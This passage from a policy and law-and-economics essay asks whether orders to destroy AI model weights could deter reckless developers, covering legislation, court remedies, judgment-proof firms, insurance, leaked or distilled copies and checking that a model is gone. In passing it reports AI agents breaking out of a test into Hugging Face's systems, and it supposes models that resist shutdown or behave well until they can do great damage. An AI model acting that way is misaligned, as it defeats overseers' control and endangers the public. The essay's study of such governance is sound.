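The final version of the bill dropped deletion and allowed only "injunctive or declaratory relief". An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, so a judge might still have interpreted those words to allow deletion, much as the FTC interpreted its own general powers. A developer could have argued that the legislature had considered deletion and removed it. No court got to decide, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

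Two years later, a bill in Congress proposed making developers preserve a model's weights instead of destroying them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to cut off users or shut a model down after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, and unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A developer that received an order would have to keep the model's weights or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

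This makes sense for an emergency power. Investigators need the model to find out what went wrong, and the developer needs it back if the government has made a mistake. The bill lets a developer ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and gives the Secretary five days to decide. It also lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", which gives a court limited room to order deletion later.

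The bill exempts incidents during structured testing, which might include some of the most worrying ones. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by then, and that the bill defines red-teaming, one exempt kind of testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", but OpenAI would no doubt disagree.

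Existing AI laws do not provide for destroying models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on fines, starting at up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that withdraws a model from the market can still keep the weights.

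Even so, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could raise p a little. Once a developer has published a safety framework, an agency can compare the developer's promises with its conduct, and employees who see it take a shortcut can cite the framework. But the power to order a model destroyed would still have to come from some other law.

### What private plaintiffs have asked for

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies and of "articles by means of which" someone could make more. The provision long predates modern AI, but Wilf-Townsend considers it a plausible basis for ordering a model's deletion, because models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word.

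*The New York Times* relied on it in 2023, when the newspaper sued OpenAI and asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend cites the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who found in early 2024 that four of the sixteen copyright complaints then pending against makers of generative AI explicitly asked courts to destroy models.

Plaintiffs can easily ask for destruction, but under section 503 a court "may" order it and doesn't have to. Before issuing a permanent injunction, US courts normally ask whether the plaintiff has suffered an injury that money can't repair, and whether the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers asked for a much milder order, to stop Anthropic training new models on their song lyrics while the case went on. The judge refused in March 2025 because the publishers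 had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

To settle a lawsuit by a group of authors, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. Losing the files was trivial for Anthropic compared with the payment, and it kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, though building a library of pirated copies was not, so the authors had little basis for demanding more.

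Destruction is easier to justify in safety cases than in copyright cases in one respect, because money can compensate a songwriter for lost royalties but not people killed by a weapon that a model helped somebody build. Wilf-Townsend notes that the FTC does not have to show irreparable injury when it seeks an injunction. A public agency with evidence of a continuing danger would therefore start from a stronger position than the music publishers did.

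Plaintiffs could ask a court to block further development of all the most advanced models, rather than of one particular model. They could quote company leaders' warnings that AI might threaten humanity to help prove that a developer knew of a danger. But recklessness usually depends on knowing about a specific risk, and an executive can believe that AI in general is dangerous while sincerely thinking that a particular test is safe.

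### Whether a judge would grant the order

Suppose an agency proves that a leading developer was reckless, and asks a judge to destroy a model that millions of people and several government departments use. Wilf-Townsend suggests that judges start with proportionality, by comparing the value of the whole model with the part of that value that came from the wrongdoing. If the developer skipped a month of testing on a lawfully trained model, that part would be tiny, so the agency would need other arguments.

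The best argument for deletion is that the developer knew of the danger. Wilf-Townsend compares deletion with the law on buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about the intrusion. They are much less forgiving of builders who knew. A reckless developer is like a builder who knew, at least where the law requires proof that the developer saw the danger.

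The judge would then consider harm to third parties, which Wilf-Townsend says courts should count. Third parties include businesses that have built a model into their operations and patients who benefit from its medical uses. This would probably be the developer's strongest argument. Its lawyers could call witnesses from hospitals, banks and schools to describe what would happen if the model suddenly disappeared, while the agency's witnesses would have to describe a disaster that might never happen.

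The developer would also propose a less drastic remedy. Courts should grant relief "no broader than necessary" to cure the harm, and Wilf-Townsend lists several ways to make a model safer without deleting it, including further training and filters that block certain requests or outputs. A filter was enough to end the government's June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. If nothing made the model safe to use, the judge could forbid its use and leave the weights in storage. To justify deletion, the agency would have to show that even a stored copy was too dangerous, perhaps because the developer could not protect it from thieves or had already broken an order to stop using it.

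These rules exist mainly to prevent future harm. A judge who thought the developer deserved a heavier punishment might say fines are the proper way to impose one. But the agency would find some support in *Kansas v. Nebraska*, a 2015 case about river water that Wilf-Townsend cites. The Supreme Court awarded Kansas more than its actual losses, partly to deter future violations.

Deletion could also destroy evidence. People who sue over harm from a model may need experts to examine it, and prosecutors may want to test whether the developer could have foreseen what the model did. California, for example, may want to examine the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion for its suit against OpenAI. In 2025, the court in the *New York Times* case required OpenAI to preserve users' chats that it would otherwise have deleted. A judge would therefore probably postpone deletion until related cases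 and appeals were over, and the delay would reduce the order's harm to the developer.

### The record of sparing large companies

Agencies may never ask for an order against a leading developer. A threat is credible only if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out after a violation. A government gains by promising in advance to destroy reckless developers' models, but much of the harm from keeping that promise would fall on the government itself. It would face angry users, disrupted businesses, lost tax revenue and the loss of a tool its own departments use.

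US prosecutors faced a similar problem after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, soon stopped auditing public companies and broke up. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

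Many lawyers concluded that convicting a large company could amount to a "corporate death penalty". In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett documents how prosecutors came to rely on deferred prosecution agreements with large companies. The company pays, promises to reform and accepts supervision, and prosecutors drop the charges if it complies. The British bank HSBC made such an agreement in 2012, paying $1.9 billion, after it failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through its accounts. A few months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because doing so could damage the economy.

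Gabriel Markoff tested the fear behind this practice in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). Markoff found no publicly traded company convicted between 2001 and 2010 that failed because of the conviction. Andersen, a private partnership whose business depended on its reputation for honesty, seems to have been unusually fragile.

Markoff's finding suggests that prosecutors spared companies partly because they overestimated the damage a conviction would do. A judge might therefore discount a developer's warning that destroying one model would ruin the company. But the companies Markoff studied could keep selling their products after a conviction, whereas a destruction order would directly remove a developer's main product. Officials who were reluctant to risk indirect harm to a bank's customers would probably be even more reluctant to cut off a model's users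 on purpose.

A developer can lower p by winning customers quickly, because the more people, companies and government departments rely on a model, the harder it becomes to order its destruction. One way to win customers quickly is to release a model before testing is complete. The threat may therefore be least effective against the developers with the most to gain from recklessness.

### Can a small chance of ruin deter?

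A destruction order requires someone to discover the reckless conduct, an agency to ask for destruction, and a court to grant an order that survives any appeal. Suppose the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the chance that an agency then asks for destruction is 20 per cent, and the chance that it then wins a final order is 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives p = 0.01, or 1 per cent. For a leading American developer today, even that seems too high, because the FTC has backed away from deletion, no safety law in force mentions it, and a judge would have many less drastic options.

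With a 1 per cent chance of a destruction order, the expected loss from a twelve-month rebuild is $70 million, compared with a $2 billion gain from cutting corners. Better detection alone could not close that gap. Even if an agency discovered every violation and always asked for destruction, courts would have to grant more than 29 per cent of its requests for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

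Supporters of the threat could reply that boards and investors, like the founder who fears ruin, may weigh a small chance of losing everything more heavily than its expected loss. Wilf-Townsend expects deletion to have this effect in private lawsuits, where it could turn small claims into "bet-the-company litigation" and let a plaintiff "impose a tax on a model developer's continued existence". Wilf-Townsend means this as a criticism, but it implies that companies would respond to the threat even if courts almost never carried it out.

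Developers might respond only after getting caught, however. A company that fears destruction can wait for a lawsuit and then pay to settle it, as many companies paid to avoid conviction after Arthur Andersen collapsed. To prevent recklessness, the fear has to influence the board when it decides whether to approve a test or release. The board would have to treat an expected loss of $70 million as nearly 29 times as large before it outweighed a $2 billion gain. Some founders might do so. Investors who own shares in many companies have less reason to, because they can afford to lose one of them, and venture capitalists already expect most of their investments to fail.

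The reply is much stronger if a destruction order would close the company instead of delaying it by a year. Customers might leave for good, lenders might demand their money back, and the best researchers might join rivals. If an order would wipe out the entire value of a $300 billion company, a 1 per cent chance of one would mean an expected loss of $3 billion, more than the $2 billion gain. The threat would then deter even a company with no unusual fear of risk, provided that its board believed the 1 per cent estimate. A developer with enough cash to retrain and customers willing to wait would have no such reason to hold back.

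## When the developer cannot pay for the harm

If a reckless test could do more damage than the developer is worth, the threat of having to pay for that damage is weaker than it should be, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Economists call such a developer judgment-proof. A court can order the developer's model destroyed even if the developer has no cash, but this helps only if the order comes before the disaster that would ruin the developer anyway.

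### Care when the harm exceeds the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone who can make an accident less likely by spending money on care. Let x be the spending on care, q(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total of care and expected harm is as low as possible:

x + q(x) × H

A company worth W, where W is less than H, can't pay more than W. It therefore keeps a different total as low as possible:

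x + q(x) × W

The developer takes care as if the harm were only W. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

Suppose a developer worth $5 billion plans a test with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $500 million, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer four times what it expected to save.

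Shavell points out that such a company may also take up activities it should avoid altogether. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. A developer might train a dangerous model for the same reason.

The problem is smaller when the law punishes only fault. Suppose a $30 million precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, the precaution saves the developer only $25 million in expected damages, so the developer does without it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, a developer that takes it owes nothing if a catastrophe happens anyway, so the precaution saves the full $50 million and is worth buying. A rule against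 recklessness can have the same advantage. But if the precaution cost $60 million, more than the most it could save, the developer would refuse it under any of these rules.

### Why taking the model adds nothing after a catastrophe

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's debts out of their own savings. The owners of a developer worth $5 billion can therefore lose at most $5 billion, whether a court takes its cash, its chips or its model.

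Suppose the model accounts for $3 billion of the developer's value. After a $50 billion catastrophe, the victims' claims would take everything the company owned. If a court also ordered the model destroyed, the owners would still lose $5 billion, and their expected loss before the test would still be $50 million. The threat of destruction would therefore give them no extra reason to be careful.

Destroying the model would also leave the victims worse off. If the bankrupt company could sell it for $3 billion, the victims would share $5 billion, or 10 cents for each dollar of harm. If a court destroyed it, they would share $2 billion, or 4 cents. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* observes that people injured by large corporations that went bankrupt have often had to accept "pennies on the dollar". A court might still decide that the model was too dangerous to sell, but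 the purpose of destroying it would then be to remove a hazard rather than to deter the developer.

Destruction has one advantage over a fine when a developer has borrowed heavily, because it can also hurt the lenders. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, explain that in a US bankruptcy, secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid before injured people. If the developer had borrowed $4 billion against its $5 billion of assets, its owners would have only $1 billion to lose, and a large fine might cost the lenders nothing. Destroying the model would destroy the lenders' collateral. Lenders who feared this might charge reckless developers more or insist on safety tests, provided they could tell which developers were reckless.

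### Losing the model after a near miss

The threat is more useful when it applies to near misses, because the developer still has something to lose after one. Suppose a reckless test has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss as well as its 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a near miss always led to a destruction order that cost the developer $2.5 billion, the order would add $500 million to its expected loss, bringing the total to $550 million, slightly more than the expected harm to society. A $2.5 billion fine after the same near miss would have the same effect.

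However, a high expected loss deters recklessness only if the developer can reduce it by taking care. For example, a precaution might halve both risks, cutting the chance of a near miss to 10 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 0.5 per cent. It would save the developer $250 million in expected losses from near misses and $25 million from catastrophes. It would save society $250 million, so the developer would have enough reason to take the precaution whenever society would want it to.

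A precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe without reducing near misses would still save society $250 million, but it would save the developer only $25 million. The developer would not spend $30 million on it, even under the threat of a destruction order for every near miss. The threat therefore encourages only those precautions against catastrophe that also reduce near misses.

The loss that would make the developer value a precaution as highly as society does is

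S = (H − W) × Δq ÷ Δn

Here Δq is how much the precaution reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Δn is how much it reduces the chance of a near miss. For the precaution that halves both risks, S is $45 billion × 0.005 ÷ 0.1, or $2.25 billion.

The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the threat can close the whole gap only if a precaution reduces the chance of a near miss by at least nine times as many percentage points as it reduces the chance of catastrophe. If near misses were only twice as common as catastrophes and the precaution halved both, S would have to be $22.5 billion. The threat would still help, but a company worth $5 billion would continue to undervalue the precaution.

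These figures also assume that every near miss leads to an order. If only one in ten did, the threat would add $50 million to the developer's expected loss instead of $500 million. Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but a near miss that stayed inside a developer's own network might be known only to its staff.

Carrying out the threat also leaves the developer with less to lose. A developer that has lost $2.5 billion and has only $2.5 billion left counts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe as an expected loss of just $25 million. It can't cause that catastrophe with the deleted model, but it may be less careful with the replacement.

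### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that lawsuits over smaller harms account for the cost of a possible catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company that made it and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater.

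Under Weil's proposal, a company that caused a smaller harm would pay compensation for it, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. In the example above, the possible harm exceeds what the developer could ever pay by $45 billion. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, that is an expected loss of $450 million. If one reckless test in five causes a smaller harm and every such harm leads to a successful lawsuit, the developer would bear the missing $450 million if damages per case were $2.25 billion. The formula for S gives the same figure, because both approaches impose the loss while the developer can still pay.

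Juries would have to decide how large the risk was. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that they ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated. Experts could testify, but they might disagree widely. If one put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, the damages would range from $225 million to $11.25 billion, more than twice what the developer is worth.

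Weil concedes that liability of this kind can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If a disaster came without warning, for example because a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages. A threat to destroy models after near misses has the same limitation.

Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and proposes giving heavy weight to the correlation between the two risks. If the best available precaution halved near misses but cut the chance of catastrophe only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the formula for S would give damages of $450 million instead of $2.25 billion. A destruction order is harder to adjust, although a court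 could limit which models it covered.

Weil's proposal would need a large change in American law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, far below $2.25 billion. The ratio would not apply directly to a destruction order, which awards no damages, but a judge would still ask whether the order was proportionate.

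Even without that legal limit, a company could be too poor for punitive damages to work. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) show in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that when the severity of accidents varies by chance, punitive damages can fully correct a company's incentives only if the company is worth at least as much as the average harm per accident. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion, a catastrophe does $50 billion of harm, and near misses do little. If there are twenty near misses for every catastrophe, the average harm is about $2.4 billion, which the developer could pay. If there are only two, the average is about $16.7 billion, more than the developer is worth.

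### How companies use limited liability

Companies do arrange their business to limit what they can lose. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the caps on liability for oil spills, and some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) cites figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. The Act came near the end of that period, so it may explain only part of the increase.

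Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a similar pattern across the US economy. They focused on work that causes disease many years later, because a large company could escape liability by handing such work to a small one that may no longer exist to pay the victims. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the study's regression analysis showed that between 1967 and 1980 small firms formed noticeably faster in relatively hazardous industries than overall industrial trends would predict.

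That fits the theory, but Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared pollution under different American states' liability laws and found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous. Liability can therefore improve safety even where some companies are partly sheltered from it.

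The clearest evidence comes from a legal change that affected some factories and not others. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution left by an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some regions had previously held parents liable merely for being able to control a subsidiary, while courts elsewhere already used a narrower rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary factories each.

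Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than higher production. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts.

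An increase of 5 to 9 per cent shows that limited liability matters, but it hardly suggests that protected companies abandon all caution. Limited liability might affect AI developers more strongly, because the harm from a catastrophe could exceed their worth by far more than the $43 million average cost of a clean-up. It might also affect them less, because their executives and staff could be among the victims.

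### Too much of some precautions and none of others

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that judgment-proof companies may take too much care, rather than too little, when they pay for safety out of the same money that would otherwise go to victims. If an accident would bankrupt the company, it would lose the money it spent on safety anyway, so it effectively gets a discount on safety equal to the chance of an accident. For the $5 billion developer that discount is only 1 per cent, so a $100 million precaution effectively costs $99 million. The discount makes almost no difference, because the developer ignores nine-tenths of the harm.

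Van 't Veld and colleagues reject Beard's result for companies without debt. They argue that such a company would pay its spare money to shareholders as dividends instead of leaving it where victims could claim it. But a fast-growing AI developer is more likely to spend spare money on chips and research. The chips could be sold to pay victims, but the company loses the knowledge gained from research when its researchers leave.

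A more troubling result for AI is that limited assets can weaken a company's incentive to take certain kinds of precautions. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish measures that prevent accidents, such as a ship's radar, from measures that limit the damage, such as lifeboats. In their example, a company has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If it cuts back on damage-limiting measures and the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24. The company's expected payment stays at 10, because an accident would take all its assets in either case.

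A company that expects any accident to ruin it will therefore buy no lifeboats, and may buy too much radar to compensate. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to spend heavily on keeping agents inside a test environment and nothing on ways to shut them down if they got out. A rule requiring the model to be destroyed after every escape would worsen this imbalance, because containing an escape quickly would not save the model.

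### Why insurance does not fill the gap

Insurance can pay for harm that a company could not cover alone, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer with $5 billion, a fair premium for full cover would be $500 million, while its expected loss without insurance is only $50 million.

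A government could make insurance compulsory. The developer would then have to pay for the full expected harm before running the test, and would cancel the test if the premium exceeded the benefit. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company also takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly, but takes no care if the insurer can't. An insurer could check whether a developer had run the required tests, but would find it harder to tell whether managers had taken worrying results seriously.

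In 2001, Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. The economist Judson Boomhower, whose research is described in the American Economic Association's *Risky business*, found that some small companies with poor environmental records left the industry in response and that environmental outcomes improved. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also exclude companies with few assets whose work would have been worthwhile.

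The framework Weil presented at Harvard (2026) includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers are not ready to provide cover on the scale this would require. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude claims arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.6 per cent of a $50 billion catastrophe.

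Insurance could also weaken the threat of destruction. If a developer could insure its model against court-ordered destruction, much of the loss would fall on the insurer. Shavell notes that courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that violates public policy. That rule would probably cover insurance that reimbursed developers for being punished for recklessness.

### Three kinds of developer

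How much of this applies to a developer depends on its size and finances. The table shows how much of the liability for a catastrophe the owners could bear at a start-up worth $5 billion, a heavily funded laboratory worth $300 billion and a technology conglomerate worth $3 trillion.

| Developer | $50 billion of harm | $1 trillion of harm | $10 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
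| Laboratory | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| Conglomerate | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The start-up has the least reason to avoid a catastrophe but the most reason to fear losing its model after a near miss. Suppose the model accounts for $4 billion of its value and it can't afford to train another. With a 20 per cent chance of a near miss, its expected loss from a destruction order is $800 million if every near miss leads to one and $80 million if only one in ten does. Even $80 million is more than the $50 million it expects to lose from a catastrophe.

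The threat fails if the start-up is already close to bankruptcy. Owners who expect to lose everything unless the next release succeeds may as well take the risk. Akey and Appel found the same tendency among polluters. Parent companies close to financial distress were among those responsible for the increase in pollution. The founders may also care less about the threat than the investors, because they can take what they have learned to a new company.

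The laboratory's position depends on whether investors keep paying its bills. Suppose it is on the scale of the largest in late 2026, earns $10 billion a quarter, spends $21 billion and has $40 billion in cash. It can continue for about eleven months without new money. If a court orders it to destroy its main model, it loses all its revenue but saves, say, $5 billion a quarter in the cost of serving customers. It then loses $16 billion a quarter, and its cash lasts seven and a half months.

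If the laboratory can rebuild in six months, destruction is an expensive delay. If rebuilding takes twelve months, it needs another $24 billion while it has almost nothing to sell. Investors might provide the money if they still thought the company was worth far more than that. If they refused, the laboratory would close, and even a 1 per cent chance of a destruction order can deter a laboratory that would close as a result. The victims of a catastrophe might still recover little, since most of the $300 billion would be expected future profits, not assets they could seize.

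The conglomerate can pay for a $50 billion catastrophe in full, so ordinary liability already gives it reason to count the whole $500 million of expected harm. Losing one model would matter comparatively little to it, since a destruction order that cost it $7 billion would take about 0.2 per cent of its value.

The developer could still make itself judgment-proof by developing the model in a subsidiary with few assets, a practice that SB 1047's clause on corporate structure would have restricted. Chemical companies already separate their dirtiest work from the parent company. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest chemical groups based in the United States. Only 6 per cent of the sites did pollution-intensive work, and most of the highest-polluting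 ones were many corporate layers below the parent.

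## Copies that survive the order

The $7 billion loss in the twelve-month rebuild example assumes that a destruction order leaves the developer without its model. A surviving copy can reduce that loss, keep the public in danger, or both, depending on who holds it.

### A copy the developer hides

A developer that keeps a secret copy doesn't need to retrain, so C and T both fall towards zero. Customers and regulators would recognise the same model if it went back on sale the next day, but the developer could train the copy a little further, wait a few months and present it as a new model. Suppose this costs $50 million and keeps the developer off the market for three months. Its loss is then $1.55 billion, less than the $2 billion it gained by cutting corners, so the threat wouldn't deter it even if an order were certain.

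The public would be no safer if the developer secretly kept a copy. A developer that had already been reckless would still have the model, and couldn't ask outside experts to test it without revealing that it existed.

An employee might also secretly keep a copy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information about AI from Google between about May 2022 and April 2023. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in 2026. Ding took documents, not model weights, but if an employee did the same with weights, the company could swear in good faith that no copies remained and be wrong.

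### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced these "open-weight" models, and that researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

A court can order a developer to delete its own copies of a published model, but it can't retrieve everyone else's. The developer could download the model again unless the order also banned it from using the model. Even a ban might cost the developer little, because any company with enough chips can sell access to a published model, and this competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. If the developer earned only $20 million a month from the model, a twelve-month ban would cost it $240 million.

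Surviving copies would still be dangerous, because people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it without monitoring. SB 1047's deletion clause would have covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer", so it would not have applied to copies held by anyone else.

A leak can have the same effect as publication. In 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers on request. The Verge reported that a downloadable copy appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, and then spread through AI communities. A court order a month after the leak requiring Meta to delete LLaMA would have achieved almost nothing, because other people already had copies. Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July.

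### Weights that someone steals

A thief who wants to avoid attention will not sell the model openly, so the developer keeps its customers and still has $7 billion to lose. The threat of destruction therefore deters the developer as much as before. But destroying the developer's copies would not remove the danger, because the remaining copy would be held by someone who had already broken the law to get it. If the thief later published the weights, the developer would also lose the profit it earns from having exclusive control of the model.

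Several security failures at AI companies became public in 2026, but none is known to have exposed a leading model's weights. In March, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) recorded that Anthropic had accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because it considered the model too dangerous for general release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Despite the word "leaked" in that title, they seem to have used the model without obtaining a copy. Anthropic could cut off their access, but that would not work against someone who had the weights.

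A third case shows how many companies an order might have to reach. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the hackers took billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data". It is unclear whether that included any customer's model. A developer ordered to destroy a model that outside companies run would also have to get them to delete their copies, and trust them when they say they have.

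### Rivals' models trained on its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers now accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission on a very large scale.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax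 redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The accusations continued through the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to senators alleging 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

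In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six firms and calling distillation the core of their strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. For example, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, months after R1 appeared. Later versions of V3 might explain this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation.

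The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw in June 2026. If the government had later ordered Anthropic to delete Fable 5, whatever Kimi-K3 had learned from it would have survived.

Such imitations weaken the threat because they leave the developer with less to lose. Suppose that rivals need four months to copy a new model, and that their cheaper versions then cut the developer's profit from $0.5 billion a month to $0.3 billion. The developer still gains $2 billion from releasing the model four months early. But if a court orders the model destroyed after the rivals catch up, a twelve-month rebuild costs the developer $4.6 billion instead of $7 billion. The chance of an order would have to exceed about 43 per cent to deter the early release, compared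 with 29 per cent before.

The danger to the public depends on what the rival copied. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their makers publish them. But the three campaigns it described targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. A model distilled for those purposes might not acquire the original's knowledge of, say, dangerous viruses.

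### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC gave Everalbum ninety days to delete its models and Rite Aid forty-five. Each company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. According to Perez, outsiders cannot readily check such statements because a company can copy weights quickly and further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise. An agency might learn to check them by supervising the company over a long period, but a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise to do so.

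An audit can find a hidden copy of a model but can't prove that none exists. Inspectors could begin with storage records, which may show where the developer saved the model, who copied it and when someone erased the files. They could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that depends on a file's exact contents, and search the developer's computers for files with the same code. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and inspectors can't search a computer or drive they don't know about. A portable drive can hold a model with 500 billion weights, which takes up one terabyte at two bytes per weight.

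Using a copy is harder to hide than storing one, because serving millions of customers takes many chips. Inspectors could also ask a developer for evidence that it trained the replacement model from scratch, which should include records of weeks or months of work on tens of thousands of chips. If the developer had no such records, the new model would probably be a disguised copy of the old one.

Another approach is to test whether a suspect model descends from the deleted one. Light further training usually leaves most weights close to their old values, so an inspector who has both sets of weights can often spot the relationship. Distillation is harder to detect because the new model has its own weights. Similar answers from the two models are weak evidence, since their developers may have trained on the same data or copied the same third model. These tests also require something from the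 original model for comparison, so a court that has every copy destroyed would lose the best evidence for identifying its descendants.

### Why removing data is not enough

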